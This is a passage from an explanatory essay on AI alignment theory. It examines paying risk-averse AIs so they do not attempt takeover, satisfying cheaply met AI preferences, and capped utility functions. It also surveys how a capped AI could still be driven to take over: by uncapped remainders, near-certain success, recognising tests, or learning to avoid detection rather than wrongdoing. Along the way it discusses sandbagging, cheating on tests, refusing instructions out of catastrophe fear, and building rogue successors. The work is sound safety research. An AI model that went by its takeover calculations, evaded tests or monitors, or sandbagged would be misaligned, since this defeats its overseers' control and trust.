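Trainers could also build the payments into ordinary training, with a method the paper calls Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the AI's attempts at a task and adjusts the AI to score higher. The trainers would choose each payment so that equal rewards add equal amounts of utility. For example, suppose each success should add 0.1 to utility and α is 0.01. An AI that starts with nothing gets $10.54 for its first success, $11.78 for its second and $69.31 for its ninth. The tenth payment would have to be infinite, so trainers must limit the total reward. An AI that behaves as though it had the intended utility function will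 then also get the highest expected reward. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, have already trained language models towards CARA by a different method, using a written description of the character they wanted.

*Risk-Averse AIs* grants that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe looks unwise, but sees nothing that would push even a clever AI to give up the preference. A CARA agent maximises expected utility, so nobody can drain its money through a cycle of trades. It also resists the common argument against caution that many risks taken together tend to average out. A CARA agent that refuses one round of a favourable gamble also refuses a hundred independent rounds, whereas many other cautious agents would accept the hundred even though they refuse one.

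### Useful work from a cautious AI

An AI this cautious with its own money can still take risks with other people's. Hedge funds employ traders who are cautious with their own savings, and design bonuses that lead them to take bigger risks with the fund's money. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests using similar incentives for AIs. A rich CARA agent can also still work hard, since it may put a lot of effort into a small gain in utility.

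Payment might even get a misaligned AI to do better work. Such an AI has a reason to do badly on purpose, called sandbagging, whenever good work would reduce its chance of taking over. Suppose that proving a theorem about AI safety would cut that chance from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe for the proof, while an AI with α at 0.01 would want $1.99. Both figures assume that the AI keeps the payment even if a later takeover attempt fails.

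It is harder to pay for work that nobody can yet judge, such as a plan for aligning a much stronger AI. The paper suggests measures such as checking a sample of the work in depth, having a second AI criticise it, and paying later. If developers needed five years to judge the plan, the $394 would grow to about $633. But payment can only reward differences in quality that someone eventually detects, or that the AI expects someone to detect.

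Another worry is that deals would remove the warnings that failed takeover attempts might give, so that the only AIs to rebel would be those that nobody could stop. When a reader raised this with Forethought, the research organisation that published the proposal, the reply was that an AI could accept payment for convincing evidence of its own misalignment, which would serve as a warning without the damage. This works only if the AI thinks revealing its goals will leave it better off, and if people take a confession as seriously as they would an attack.

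### Preferences that are cheap to satisfy

Some unintended preferences may not need reshaping because they are already easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 essay by Alex Mallen, gives the example of an AI that wants a grader to give it a high score. Developers could award the score, provided that they hadn't caught the AI undermining their control. The essay compares such preferences to hunger, which can drive people to steal but is compatible with being a good person. Most stable societies try to let people eat without stealing.

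To find out what would satisfy an AI, developers would offer it real choices during ordinary tasks. One option would be a guaranteed reward, perhaps with a small bonus for good work. The other would be a 99% chance of whatever the AI most wants that takes few resources to provide, and a neutral outcome otherwise. Developers would adjust the guaranteed reward until the AI was roughly indifferent, then provide that reward throughout deployment. An AI whose preferences all take few resources to satisfy should attempt a takeover only if it thinks its chance of success is above 99% of the chance that developers will keep providing the reward. For instance, if it is 90% sure of receiving the reward, it needs a chance of success above about 89%.

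So the AI has to trust its developers, and it must not be too confident of winning. The developers also have to find out what it wants, which may be the hardest part. In the essay's test of a version of the procedure, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own. The procedure also assumes that the AI's wishes can be met separately in each task. Developers can't run repeated honest experiments on a wish for permanent storage, because in the end they will either store the model or not.

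Satisfying an AI might make it less useful, for example if it kept trying after its code had failed ten times because it wanted a high score. More training might fix this, but it might also teach the AI to want more than developers can easily give. On the other hand, an AI that no longer had to worry about its score might stop cheating on tests and do better work where nobody can check it.

The proposal also requires that nearly all of the AI's unintended preferences be easy to satisfy, and a concern for the long run may well not be. Redwood Research lists preferences about distant places and times among those that are hard to satisfy, since developers have little control over what happens there. In the essay's example, easily satisfied preferences make up 90% of an AI's motivation and an ambitious, misaligned goal makes up the other 10%. Once developers satisfy the 90%, the ambitious goal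 has nearly all the influence over what the AI does next.

The bookkeeping system would face the same problem. If its developers guaranteed correct accounts whatever it did, the smallest weight on tea would be enough to govern its behavior, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario. The guarantee therefore has to depend on how the system behaves. If the system loses the guarantee when its developers catch it misbehaving, its concern for the accounts still gives it a reason to behave, but that reason weakens as it gets better at avoiding detection.

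### Whether the value of the future has a limit

Philosophers discuss bounds as claims about what is good, not as designs for an AI. In an essay for *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare two prospects. The first is a guaranteed free, happy and prosperous society that never leaves the Solar System. The second is a 0.001% chance of a near-best future across all 10²² stars that people could affect, with human extinction otherwise. If value rises in proportion to resources, the second prospect is better by a factor of at least 10¹⁷. Many people find that conclusion fanatical. A limit on value is one way to avoid it, but it brings the problems of timidity.

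A limit on the value of the whole universe might change little in practice. The universe may contain a vast number of other civilisations, in which case everything humanity does makes only a tiny difference to the total. Over so small a range, a curve that levels off is almost a straight line, as it was for the agent with a million dollars. Someone with this view could believe in the limit and still prefer the long shot. (CARA is an exception, because its curvature over a given range doesn't depend on what exists elsewhere.)

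The alternative is to limit the value of the difference that humanity makes. Then the Solar System society can come close to the limit, whatever happens in other galaxies. But this view can rank an option above one that stochastically dominates it in total value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill then ask how such a view should combine good things with bad ones. It could subtract the bad from the good and apply the limit to the result, or apply a limit to each and then subtract. Suppose x units of good have a value of 1 − e^(−x/2), and x units of bad have the negative of that value.

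| Future | Subtract first | Limit each first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units of good, 1 of bad | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 5 units of good, none of bad | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Limiting the value of good things and the value of bad things separately makes small amounts of bad extremely important. Suppose a happy society around one star is worth at least half of the maximum, and one misery-filled star system is equally bad. A civilisation that fills 10²² stars and devotes one of them to misery then loses at least half of the maximum value, however well everything else goes.

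Subtracting first avoids this but has its own odd consequence. Suppose a million galaxies of misery are exactly balanced by many more galaxies of happiness, so the total is zero. Adding one happy society around one star would then turn a future no better than extinction into an excellent one. If there is also no limit on how bad things can get, a small risk of a terrible future can make extinction look preferable. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that only a narrow group of bounded views would count a wide range of futures as nearly ideal, and they doubt that any of them is right.

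Someone unsure whether value has a limit needs a common scale for the rival views. Suppose a person gives equal credence to one unbounded view and two bounded ones, and sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on all three. If the Solar System society scores 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each bounded view, its average is about 0.53. But around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe people could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On this scale, the discovery would have cut the unbounded view's influence over any choice of a fixed size to less than a billionth of its previous level, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call absurd. The methods they find more plausible put more at stake on the unbounded view, giving it more influence than the bounded views over choices between good futures.

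Developers can set much of this aside because they are choosing what an AI will want and don't have to find the true theory of value. A low limit on the value of the difference the AI itself makes may be sensible to build into a bookkeeping system, even if it is a doubtful account of goodness. Developers still have to decide how to combine good and bad, though. The condition on wB assumed that long-run value could never fall below zero. If the system also had an unlimited dislike of coffee, a cap on the value of tea would not satisfy that condition.

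## How the long run can still govern a capped agent

A dislike of coffee can defeat a cap on tea because the cap doesn't apply to that dislike. Caps can also fail in other ways, some of which would be very hard to notice in testing.

### A remainder with no cap

Take the CARA agent from the last section and add a tiny term with no limit to its utility function:

u(W) = 1 − e^(−0.01W) + εW, where W is its wealth in dollars and ε is 10⁻¹⁵ per dollar.

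In a $1,000 gamble, the new term adds at most 10⁻¹² to the agent's utility. Without it, the agent would accept about $69 instead of a 50% chance of $1,000. The new term raises that figure by about a ten-billionth of a dollar, which no experimenter could measure.

Now let W be 10²⁰ dollars, or 250,000 times the world's present wealth. The new term adds 10⁵, while the capped part still adds at most 1. A takeover with a one-in-50,000 chance of winning that much has an expected utility of about 2, while a guaranteed payment of all the world's present wealth has a utility of only 1.4. The original argument therefore applies again, with ε as the small weight.

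The AI that is risk-averse in points but also wants paperclips has the same structure, with paperclips as the remainder. *Risk-Averse AIs* relies on training with real money to change such goals in a rational, well-informed AI. But the agent with the remainder is rational and well informed, and when it starts from nothing, it chooses cautiously in every gamble trainers are likely to offer. Training with real money can therefore rule out a large uncapped concern more easily than a small one. Testing with prizes of up to $100,000, as the paper proposes, would raise the remainder's contribution only to 10⁻¹⁰.

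One reply is that training may favour simple utility functions, and an extra term makes a function less simple. That makes the remainder less likely to arise from training on gambles, but it could still come from another part of the AI's training.

In theory, developers could also run a sharper test by giving the agent $10,000 and then offering it either $400 for sure or a 50% chance of $1,000. A pure CARA agent takes the $400, as it would at any level of wealth. The agent with the remainder gambles, because above about $3,000 another dollar adds less than ε to the capped part of its utility. In practice, its choice would depend on a utility difference of about 10⁻¹³, and the pure CARA agent's on a difference of about 10⁻⁴⁴, so the slightest noise in either agent's decisions would hide the result.

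The same arithmetic complicates the advice to pay AIs far more than the minimum. A well-paid AI has almost satisfied its capped concern, so its small concern for the distant future would govern any choice that didn't put its pay at risk.

### Near-certain success

Even an agent with no remainder will attempt a takeover if it is confident enough of winning. Suppose an AI is sure to receive pay worth $800 in total. Its utility is then 1 − e^(−8), or about 0.9997. If a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, it will attempt one only if its chance of success is above about 99.97%.

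| Total pay | Chance that people pay | Takeover is worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|
| $394 | 100% | 98.1% |
| $800 | 100% | 99.97% |
| $1,600 | 100% | 99.99999% |
| $800 | 99% | 98.97% |
| $1,600 | 99% | 99.00% |

Higher pay soon stops deterring a takeover if the AI has any doubt about receiving it. An AI that sees a 1% chance of a broken promise will attempt a takeover that is 99.5% likely to succeed, however much it is promised.

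An AI would need very good evidence to be 99.97% confident that a takeover would succeed, since it couldn't rehearse one. An apparent opportunity might also be a test. If one in a thousand such opportunities is a test that the AI can't recognise, its chance of success is at most 99.9%, which is too low. But a more capable AI would probably be better at recognising tests, and in time it might have enough control over its surroundings for a test to make no difference.

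Critics of the proposal object that it may only postpone takeover attempts until they are likely to succeed. An AI that gets paid while it waits has little reason to hurry. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests using the waiting time, and notes that the less confident AI could be the same AI earlier in training, rather than an earlier model. At that point, it can't rule out that the training run will fail or that monitors are watching.

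The critics also point out that people might stop paying. Companies fail and governments change, so an AI might see its employer as a permanent danger and a takeover as a risk it has to run only once. If the payments have a 1% chance each year of ending permanently, they have a 63% chance of ending within a century. A CARA agent, however, cares mainly about its next few hundred dollars. At $10 a day, it is so likely to receive them that a takeover would still need about a 99.97% chance of success to be worth attempting. At 10 cents a day, collecting $394 takes almost eleven years, and the required chance falls to about 97%. (Both figures ignore discounting.) This is another reason to pay more than the minimum and to pay quickly.

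Once the AI's confidence passes the threshold, a small gain does not hold it back. With $800 guaranteed, even a takeover that was certain to succeed would add only about 0.0003 to its utility, but the AI would still choose it if nothing counted against taking over.

On the other hand, even a slight dislike of seizing power can be enough to prevent a takeover. Suppose the AI trusts people to pay it, and its dislike subtracts 0.001 from the utility of seizing power. It will then refuse even a takeover that is certain to succeed. For a risk-neutral agent, a large enough prize would outweigh such a slight dislike, but a cap can let it affect the decision. If the AI sees a 1% chance that people won't pay, the dislike has to subtract slightly more than 0.01.

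### Making sure of a limited goal

An agent with a limited goal may still use a lot of resources to make sure it has achieved it. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can always gain something by becoming more certain that there are ten, and it gains nothing by stopping. It might build a better scanner, a second scanner to check the first, and a fence around both. Bostrom calls this kind of failure infrastructure profusion.

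The agent's utility is bounded, so a bound alone doesn't prevent the problem. But the example depends on the agent wanting nothing else. Suppose the bookkeeping system's concern for tea stops growing at a hundred billion drinkers and is worth at most a tenth of a day's accounts. The system believes the world has reached that number, with a 1% chance that it has miscounted. A perfect recount, plus recruiting any missing drinkers, would then be worth at most a thousandth of a day's accounts, or about a minute and a half of the system's time, so it wouldn't stop work for an afternoon to hold a census.

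Each check also leaves less doubt for the next one to remove. So although Carlsmith's AI could use a galaxy to recheck its one paperclip, it would not risk much to get the galaxy.

Seizing power is an especially poor way to protect something that is already safe. If an agent is 99.9999% sure that it has its ten paperclips, seizing power can reduce its chance of failure by at most one in a million. If the attempt had a two-in-a-million chance of provoking people to destroy the paperclips, it would leave the agent worse off.

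These drawbacks disappear when the agent is powerful enough and has no other use for the resources it uses up. An AI that could safely turn an empty planet into scanners would lose nothing by doing so, however little the scanners helped its goal. If people lived there, the harm to them would deter the AI only if it cared about them or they could still interfere with its goal.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considered an agent designed to stop sooner. A satisficer can stop once its expected utility reaches a set level. If each paperclip is worth one unit and the level is 9, the agent can stop when it is 90% sure of having made ten, without counting them again.

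Armstrong argued that a satisficer able to rewrite itself might still become dangerous. A maximiser with the same utility function always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, so it does at least as well as the satisficer would (unless others punish it for being a maximiser). If planning is hard for the satisficer but rewriting itself is easy, the simplest way to reach its target may be to become a maximiser and do the planning as one.

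A commenter on the post gave an example in which an agent can reach its target only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, or 10 if she turns down the 9. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because it meets her target, so her expected total is 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would turn down the 9 and get 10, which would make the expected total 9, so Sally rewrites herself into a maximiser before the toss.

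Whether this problem applies to a capped agent depends on what the cap limits. Another commenter compared two agents:

- The first caps the average. It calculates the expected number of paperclips and ignores any excess over 9. It is content with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the average is 10.
- The second caps each outcome. It gives 10¹⁰¹ paperclips the same value as 9, so it would much rather have 9 for certain.

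Armstrong's satisficer resembles the first agent. It values every paperclip fully and limits only its effort, so if it becomes a maximiser, it has no limit left. A CARA agent resembles the second. It is already a maximiser, and the limit is part of what it maximises, so it can't lose the limit by becoming one. The drawback is that it never has a reason to stop checking, unless checking uses up something it cares about.

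Either agent might also build a machine to gather resources for it. Once the machine had gathered enough, the agent would need some further reason to switch it off.

### Outcomes far below zero

The CARA function can't rise above 1, but it has no lower limit. An appendix to *Risk-Averse AIs* shows how much this matters with the example of an AI that wants to create blue paperclips and prevent red ones. The AI's score is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones, and each dollar buys one more blue paperclip or prevents one red one. At a score of −2,000, with α still at 0.01, the AI's utility is 1 − e²⁰, or about −485 million.

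A one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red paperclips lowers the AI's expected utility by almost 5, and no number of blue paperclips can raise it by more than 1. So the AI would give up a nearly certain supply of blue paperclips, however large, to avoid that tiny chance. The bound protects the AI from a Pascal's mugger who promises a huge reward, but not from one who threatens a terrible outcome.

The appendix argues that such an AI would not necessarily seize power to make catastrophes impossible, though that may seem to follow. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that creates 2,000 red paperclips. A takeover has a 50% chance of success, and success would prevent the catastrophe. If the AI cooperates, it has a 51% chance of receiving $394, which it can spend on blue paperclips even if the catastrophe happens.

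| Outcome | If the AI attempts a takeover | If it cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, with nothing to offset it | 10% | 9.8% |
| Catastrophe, partly offset by 394 blue paperclips | 0% | 10.2% |
| No catastrophe | 90% | 80% |

The AI cooperates, even though this doubles the overall chance of catastrophe. For an agent this averse to losses, adding 394 blue paperclips makes the catastrophe only about a fiftieth as bad. The AI therefore gives most weight to catastrophes with nothing to offset them, which are slightly less likely if it cooperates. The minimum payment is just over $393, as it was without any catastrophe. If the catastrophe is severe and has the same chance of occurring unless the AI takes over, its size and probability barely affect the minimum payment.

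The result requires that money still be useful in a catastrophe. Let m be the chance that the AI, if paid, could use its pay to offset one. If p is the chance of a successful takeover and q the chance of payment, cooperation reduces the risk of an unrelieved catastrophe more than a takeover attempt does only if

q × m > p.

With a 50% chance of a successful takeover and a 99% chance of payment, m must be above about 50.5%.

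Critics give examples in which m could be close to zero. An adversary might threaten to launch red paperclips into space and then destroy the Earth, leaving nowhere to make blue ones. Or the AI might believe that a coming war will decide whether the universe fills with red paperclips. It would then place almost no value on sums too small to affect who wins but a great deal on a sum large enough to win the war, so its attitude to money would look nothing like CARA.

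Defenders reply that developers can watch the AI more closely than an outsider can, so they can tie rewards more reliably to what it does. A threatening message might also be a test, and developers could offer an extra reward for reporting such messages. These replies give the AI reasons to doubt the threat, but they help less if it believes the threat and thinks no reward could offset it.

An AI that isn't considering a takeover might still disobey orders for fear of a catastrophe. *Risk-Averse AIs* considers one that values only human welfare. It might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly improve people's lives but would add a tiny chance of a hellish future. It might even try to make humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. Paying the AI can again reduce the problem. If it is 50% sure that it could receive and spend its pay during a catastrophe, it will follow an instruction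 that roughly doubles the risk of one. At 90%, it will accept about ten times the risk. When the risk starts out very low, an instruction could easily multiply it by a thousand, and the AI would then follow it only if it were more than 99.9% sure that it could receive and spend its pay.

The paper therefore advises against combining CARA with a goal of maximising welfare without constraints. It suggests that CARA works better with a goal such as following instructions within rules, because the worst outcome for an AI with that goal would be an outrageous act of disobedience, which it can usually avoid by obeying.

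Developers might instead try to put a floor under the AI's utility. This would limit how much anyone could extract from the AI by threatening it, but an AI already at the floor would have nothing to lose and might take any gamble.

### Taking over to make the future more predictable

A cautious AI might also seek control because human history is unpredictable. If it accepts its pay and makes a few hundred paperclips, that could change which route someone takes home, then which children are born, and a century later which companies people start. The world could end up with many more paperclips or many fewer. The effects of a failed takeover would be just as unpredictable. A risk-averse agent prefers the outcome of a successful takeover, because the number of paperclips would then depend mostly on the AI.

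To measure this effect, another appendix to *Risk-Averse AIs* adds the same kind of random variation to every outcome except a successful takeover, which yields exactly 1,000 extra paperclips. The AI again has a 50% chance of success and a 51% chance of payment. Without the variation, the payment has to buy more than 392.95 paperclips. With variation of any size, a payment that buys 393.18 is enough, which is less than a quarter of a paperclip more.

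The reason is that for a CARA agent, independent variation multiplies the shortfall from the maximum utility of 1 by some number M. After a failed takeover, which has a 50% chance, the shortfall is M. If the AI cooperates, it is M when people don't pay, which has a 49% chance, and M × e^(−0.01x) when they pay enough for x paperclips. As M grows, the shortfall that remains after a successful takeover stops mattering, and the comparison becomes

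0.49 + 0.51e^(−0.01x) < 0.5.

M has cancelled out. More unpredictability makes cooperation worse, but it makes a failed takeover worse by the same factor.

That depends on the variation being the same in both cases. If M were more than about 2% higher after unpaid cooperation than after a failed takeover, and both were very large, no payment would be enough, because 0.49 times the higher M would exceed 0.5 times the lower M. Again, the AI's trust matters more than the size of the payment. At a 99% chance of payment, M could be almost 50 times as high after unpaid cooperation and some payment would still work.

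Critics add that a sufficiently powerful AI might see people as the main source of unpredictability and be nearly sure it could remove them. But an AI that is more likely to succeed at a takeover than to be paid would attempt one anyway, so unpredictability adds little to that danger.

### Whether an agent would reason its way out of its cap

All of these calculations assume that the agent keeps its cap. But it might decide that preferring $394 to an almost equal chance of getting the universe is a mistake, and correct that preference.

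Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives a general reason to expect otherwise. An agent judges a proposed change to its final goals by the goals it has now, and a future self with different goals would probably serve its current ones less well. Suppose an AI with a guaranteed $800 considers removing its cap. Without the cap, it would stake everything on a takeover with a 50% chance of success. By its current goals, that gamble is worth 0.5 and the guaranteed $800 is worth 0.9997, so it keeps the cap.

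Bostrom listed exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others would trust it in a deal, which could give an AI a reason to adopt a cap and let people verify it. An agent might also discard part of its utility function to free up storage, if that part was unlikely to affect any decision. For example, an AI with an α of 0.000001 is almost risk-neutral about everyday sums. If it never expected to handle larger ones, it could decide to delete the curve to save memory.

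Agents with some other kinds of risk aversion have an additional reason to change. Under rank-dependent utility theory, an agent can give the worst outcomes extra weight because they are the worst. This weighting violates the standard axioms of expected utility and can leave the agent open to a money pump, a cycle of trades that loses it money. A CARA agent satisfies the axioms and so avoids the usual money pumps. *Risk-Averse AIs* adds that if the agent's probabilities are coherent, it also avoids Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens.

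Some cautious agents would refuse one favourable bet but accept a hundred. Such an agent could notice that life consists of many bets and start to treat each one as a risk-neutral agent would. Copies of an AI could reach the same conclusion about the bets they face separately, and agree to ignore risk for their common benefit.

A CARA agent that refuses one round would also refuse a hundred. It accepts a gamble with payoff X only if the average of e^(−αX) is below 1. The averages for independent rounds multiply, so if the average for one round is above 1, the average for a hundred rounds is that number to the hundredth power, which is even further above 1.

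With α at 0.01, the agent refuses an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, because the average of e^(−αx), where x is the profit in dollars, is about 1.43, which is above 1. A hundred rounds of this bet have an expected profit of $5,000 and only about one chance in 2,300 of losing any money. Most people would find that hard to turn down, but the agent refuses again because the average is now about 3 × 10¹⁵. Its caution is consistent because its utility falls steeply with losses, which is also why it is so afraid of red paperclips.

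Real AIs could only approximate CARA, and the approximation might leave them open to some of these traps. *Risk-Averse AIs* replies that any agent with limited computing power has this problem, and that changing its preferences wouldn't solve it.

These arguments show that a CARA agent has no reason to abandon its cap, but they don't favour CARA over risk neutrality. A risk-neutral agent also satisfies the axioms, and by Bostrom's reasoning it would also want to keep its goals, as would the agent with the remainder of 10⁻¹⁵ per dollar. An agent that reflects on its goals tends to keep whatever training produced, including any flaw in the cap.

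Moral philosophy might do more to undermine a cap. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests paying AIs to work on it, and an AI that did so competently would probably be unsure which moral theory is true. If it gave even slight credence to a theory on which value has no limit, and combined theories as Beckstead and Thomas describe, its own utility function would gain an uncapped remainder and so have no limit either.

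Defenders answer that people who study moral philosophy are nearly always risk-averse with their own money. These people also often accept a conclusion in a seminar without acting on it, partly because they follow a rule against doing anything too extreme. An AI might treat its cap as a similar rule and obey it while doubting that it reflects the truth about value. Its trainers would then have to teach it not to act on some of its conclusions.

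## Whether concerns are added up: rules, shares and compromise

An agent that obeys a rule even when its own reasoning about value recommends otherwise no longer adds everything up, so it does not fit the fourth premise of the stakes magnification argument. Under that premise, near-term and long-run value go into a single sum with fixed weights, so enough tea makes up for any loss of accounts.

What the bookkeeping system does can depend on whether it adds up its concerns. Suppose it finds a password that would let it empty the company's bank account and start buying influence. By using the password, it would lose the equivalent of 1,000 days' accounts and gain a 10% chance of 10¹⁸ extra tea drinkers. At a trillion drinkers for each day's accounts, that chance is worth 100,000 days' accounts, so a system that adds up its concerns uses the password.

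### The same temptation without a sum

Suppose instead that the system first rules out every option involving theft, then adds up its concerns over only the remaining options. It now keeps the accounts. Raising the prize to 10⁴⁵ drinkers changes nothing, because the system never weighs the option of stealing. Carlsmith compares such constraints to filters. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest possible action.

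A rule that filters out theft prevents that crime, but the long run still governs the choice among permitted options. Suppose the system could also drop its work for 1,000 days and write to governments about tea, with a one-in-a-million chance of gaining 10²⁴ more drinkers. The system values that chance as much as a million days of accounts, and writing letters isn't theft, so it abandons the accounts.

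A motive might also be active only in certain contexts. If the system cares about tea only while ordering supplies for the office kitchen, then tea gives it no reason to use the password when it finds it during an audit. It would be more likely to use the password if it found it while paying the tea merchant. Even then, a takeover takes time. If the plan needs 50 sessions and the motive has a 90% chance of being active in each, the chance that it is active in all of them is about 0.5%. But the system could get around this by using a single session to write a program that finishes the job, or to leave instructions for its later self.

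Carlsmith thinks companies have reason to build something similar on purpose. An AI could pursue a long-term outcome only because someone instructed it to, and have no interest in the outcome otherwise. Different copies would get different instructions, so they would not all share one goal.

Finally, each concern might get a share of resources or influence. If tea gets a thousandth of the system's working time, or about a minute and a half a day, it gets no extra time when the prize is bigger. But stealing money with a password might take less than a minute, so limiting time is poor protection. A share of money can also grow. If the tea fund earns 5% a year while the accounts budget stays the same size, a fund that starts with a thousandth of the total will match the budget after about 142 years.

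Giving each concern a share of the votes is safer. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord developed the idea of a moral parliament for people unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory has delegates in proportion to its credibility, and the delegates bargain before they vote. If the system's parliament has 999 delegates for accounts and one for tea, the tea delegate always loses a simple majority vote.

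Bargaining gives the tea delegate more of a chance. Suppose everyone bargains as if a lottery would settle any dispute, so the tea delegate would win one day in a thousand and spend it on tea. It can offer to give up those days in return for the password. If the password is used, the other delegates lose 1,000 days' accounts. They would expect to lose only one day's accounts in a lottery over the password, so they want 999 days in compensation. The tea delegate can give up only a thousandth of a day each day, so making up the difference would take more than 2,700 years. If the theft lost them a single day's accounts, the tea delegate could make it up in under three years, and the others might well agree.

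The outcome depends on how much the theft would damage the accounts, and a capable agent may be able to keep that damage small. The size of the prize hardly matters, because a larger prize makes the tea delegate more eager but gives it nothing more to offer.

### Whether capable agents have to add

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) rejects every premise of a familiar argument that sophisticated AIs will not have motives like these. Bales traces the argument to Omohundro and Yudkowsky. Its premises are that an agent whose preferences break the axioms of expected utility theory can fall victim to a money pump, and that developers work hard to make AIs too competent for that. It concludes that capable AIs will behave as if they maximise expected utility.

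One of the axioms, continuity, applies to strict rules. It requires that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of C is small enough. A system that will not accept any chance of committing theft, however small, breaks this axiom. Bales finds that nobody has shown how to exploit such an agent. The closest result is that it will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of the worst outcome, and also a penny to avoid a 1% or a 0.1% risk. That may be foolish, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so it isn't a guaranteed loss.

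Bales also doubts that competence requires avoiding exploitation altogether. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. On a board of three, if Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Democracies can do something similar when one government replaces another. Yet both companies and democracies survive fierce competition. Bales presents this only as suggestive evidence, but it counts against the idea that an internal parliament must be a handicap.

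Someone can exploit an agent's circular preferences only if they know about them, want to take advantage, and have the right things to trade. Fraudsters and better-informed investors can take money even from a perfectly coherent agent. Coherence also takes computing power, and effort that developers could have spent on making the AI better at finance. Bales expects competitive pressure to push AIs towards maximising expected utility in situations where people are likely to exploit them, or in common situations, which do not include a chance to seize the galaxy.

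Even perfect coherence would tell us little about what an AI wants. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. The agent may have wanted a different item each time, even though its trades look irrational. Bales points out that any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. A bookkeeping system that assigned utility only to acting lawfully would maximise expected utility and leave the password alone.

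Nor do the axioms require an agent to add its separate concerns. Let N be the fraction of the accounts that is correct, from 0 to 1, and L the number of extra tea drinkers, and suppose the system's utility is

N × (1 + L/10¹²).

This system maximises expected utility, but if the theft would ruin all the accounts, no amount of tea makes it worthwhile, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. This protection can fail if even 1% of the accounts survive a successful theft. With 10¹⁸ drinkers, the system's utility would then be about 10,000, and a 10% chance of that is worth far more than the 1 it gets from honest work.

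Harsanyi's theorem does not force the system's utility to be a weighted sum, because the system cares whether good accounts and plentiful tea occur together. It prefers a coin toss between both and neither to a coin toss between only the accounts and only the tea, even though each concern is equally likely to be satisfied in either toss. The premise that concerns add up therefore needs support beyond coherence.

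Carlsmith points out that someone with a rule against lying may refuse to lie today even if refusing will lead them to tell five lies later. No single goal, such as minimising the number of lies, explains that. Yet the person's preferences can be consistent at every moment, and the theorems do not require them to stay the same over time. He also thinks that small losses from incoherence matter much less in practice than qualities such as energy and charisma.

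### Why concern for outcomes might win anyway

Carlsmith takes a simpler version of the worry more seriously. If an AI must make money without breaking the law, its drive to make money works against its drive to obey the law whenever breaking the law would be profitable, and this pressure grows as the AI gets better at pursuing money.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect rules to fail under this kind of pressure. In reply to the objection that today's AIs behave strangely only in extreme cases, they argue that a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike its training because it would have more options. An AI that won't lie might then find a way to take over without lying. Carlsmith discusses this as the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, and notes that even an AI with perfectly human scruples would look for a scrupulous way to take over.

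The more routes to takeover an AI has, the less likely its rules are to cover them all. Suppose the rules have a 99% chance of covering each route, independently of the others. The chance that they cover every route is about 90% with ten routes and about one in 23,000 with a thousand. This is why Carlsmith is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, especially if their developers also close off routes with better security.

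Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, partly agrees with Yudkowsky. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he defines consequentialist preferences as preferences about the state of the world after a course of action, mainly long after it. He strongly expects a superintelligence to have some preferences of this kind, because wanting ambitious things to happen is the best way to get them done. But he thinks it could also have other kinds of preferences, and he answers three arguments that it would not.

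One argument is that AIs concerned only with outcomes would outcompete the rest. Byrnes expects a single AI to prevail, but doubts that it would need to care only about outcomes to do so. The mathematician John von Neumann, like everyone else, cared about more than outcomes, yet Byrnes is confident that the equivalent of a million sped-up, telepathic copies of him could prevent any rival AI from appearing. This reply offers limited comfort, since an AI that powerful would already have taken over.

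Another argument is that an AI reflecting on its motives would let its concern for outcomes override all the others. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong or at least overstated. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend puts their intelligence into being one, whereas people often picture an AI's other motives as rules it obeys grudgingly while looking for loopholes. Similarly, a bookkeeping system that cared about being trustworthy wouldn't treat an unguarded password as a loophole to exploit.

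Byrnes does worry about an argument based on training. Trainers reward what they can see, so the reward doesn't distinguish between avoiding bad behaviour and avoiding getting caught. He expects a powerful learner to learn to avoid getting caught. A rule against theft would then really be a rule against detectable theft, and would stop protecting anyone once the AI could steal undetected. Byrnes thinks a different kind of reward, closer to whatever gives people compassion, would probably solve this, but nobody yet knows how to write one.

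Rules also have to hold when an AI builds other AIs. A system that refuses to lie might build a successor that lies on its behalf, whereas one that wants more tea drinkers has an obvious reason to build a successor that wants them too. Carlsmith mentions this problem, but suggests that a good enough rule would exclude building an unsafe successor, as it would other misbehaviour. Most people would, after all, blame a man who built a robot to kill his neighbour.

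### Refusing to go rogue

Carlsmith hopes that a safe AI's decisive motive will be to reject options for going rogue. Such an AI need not share people's long-term aims, and ideally it has no long-term aims beyond those in its instructions. It judges whether each available action would be a grab for power and doesn't take those that would.

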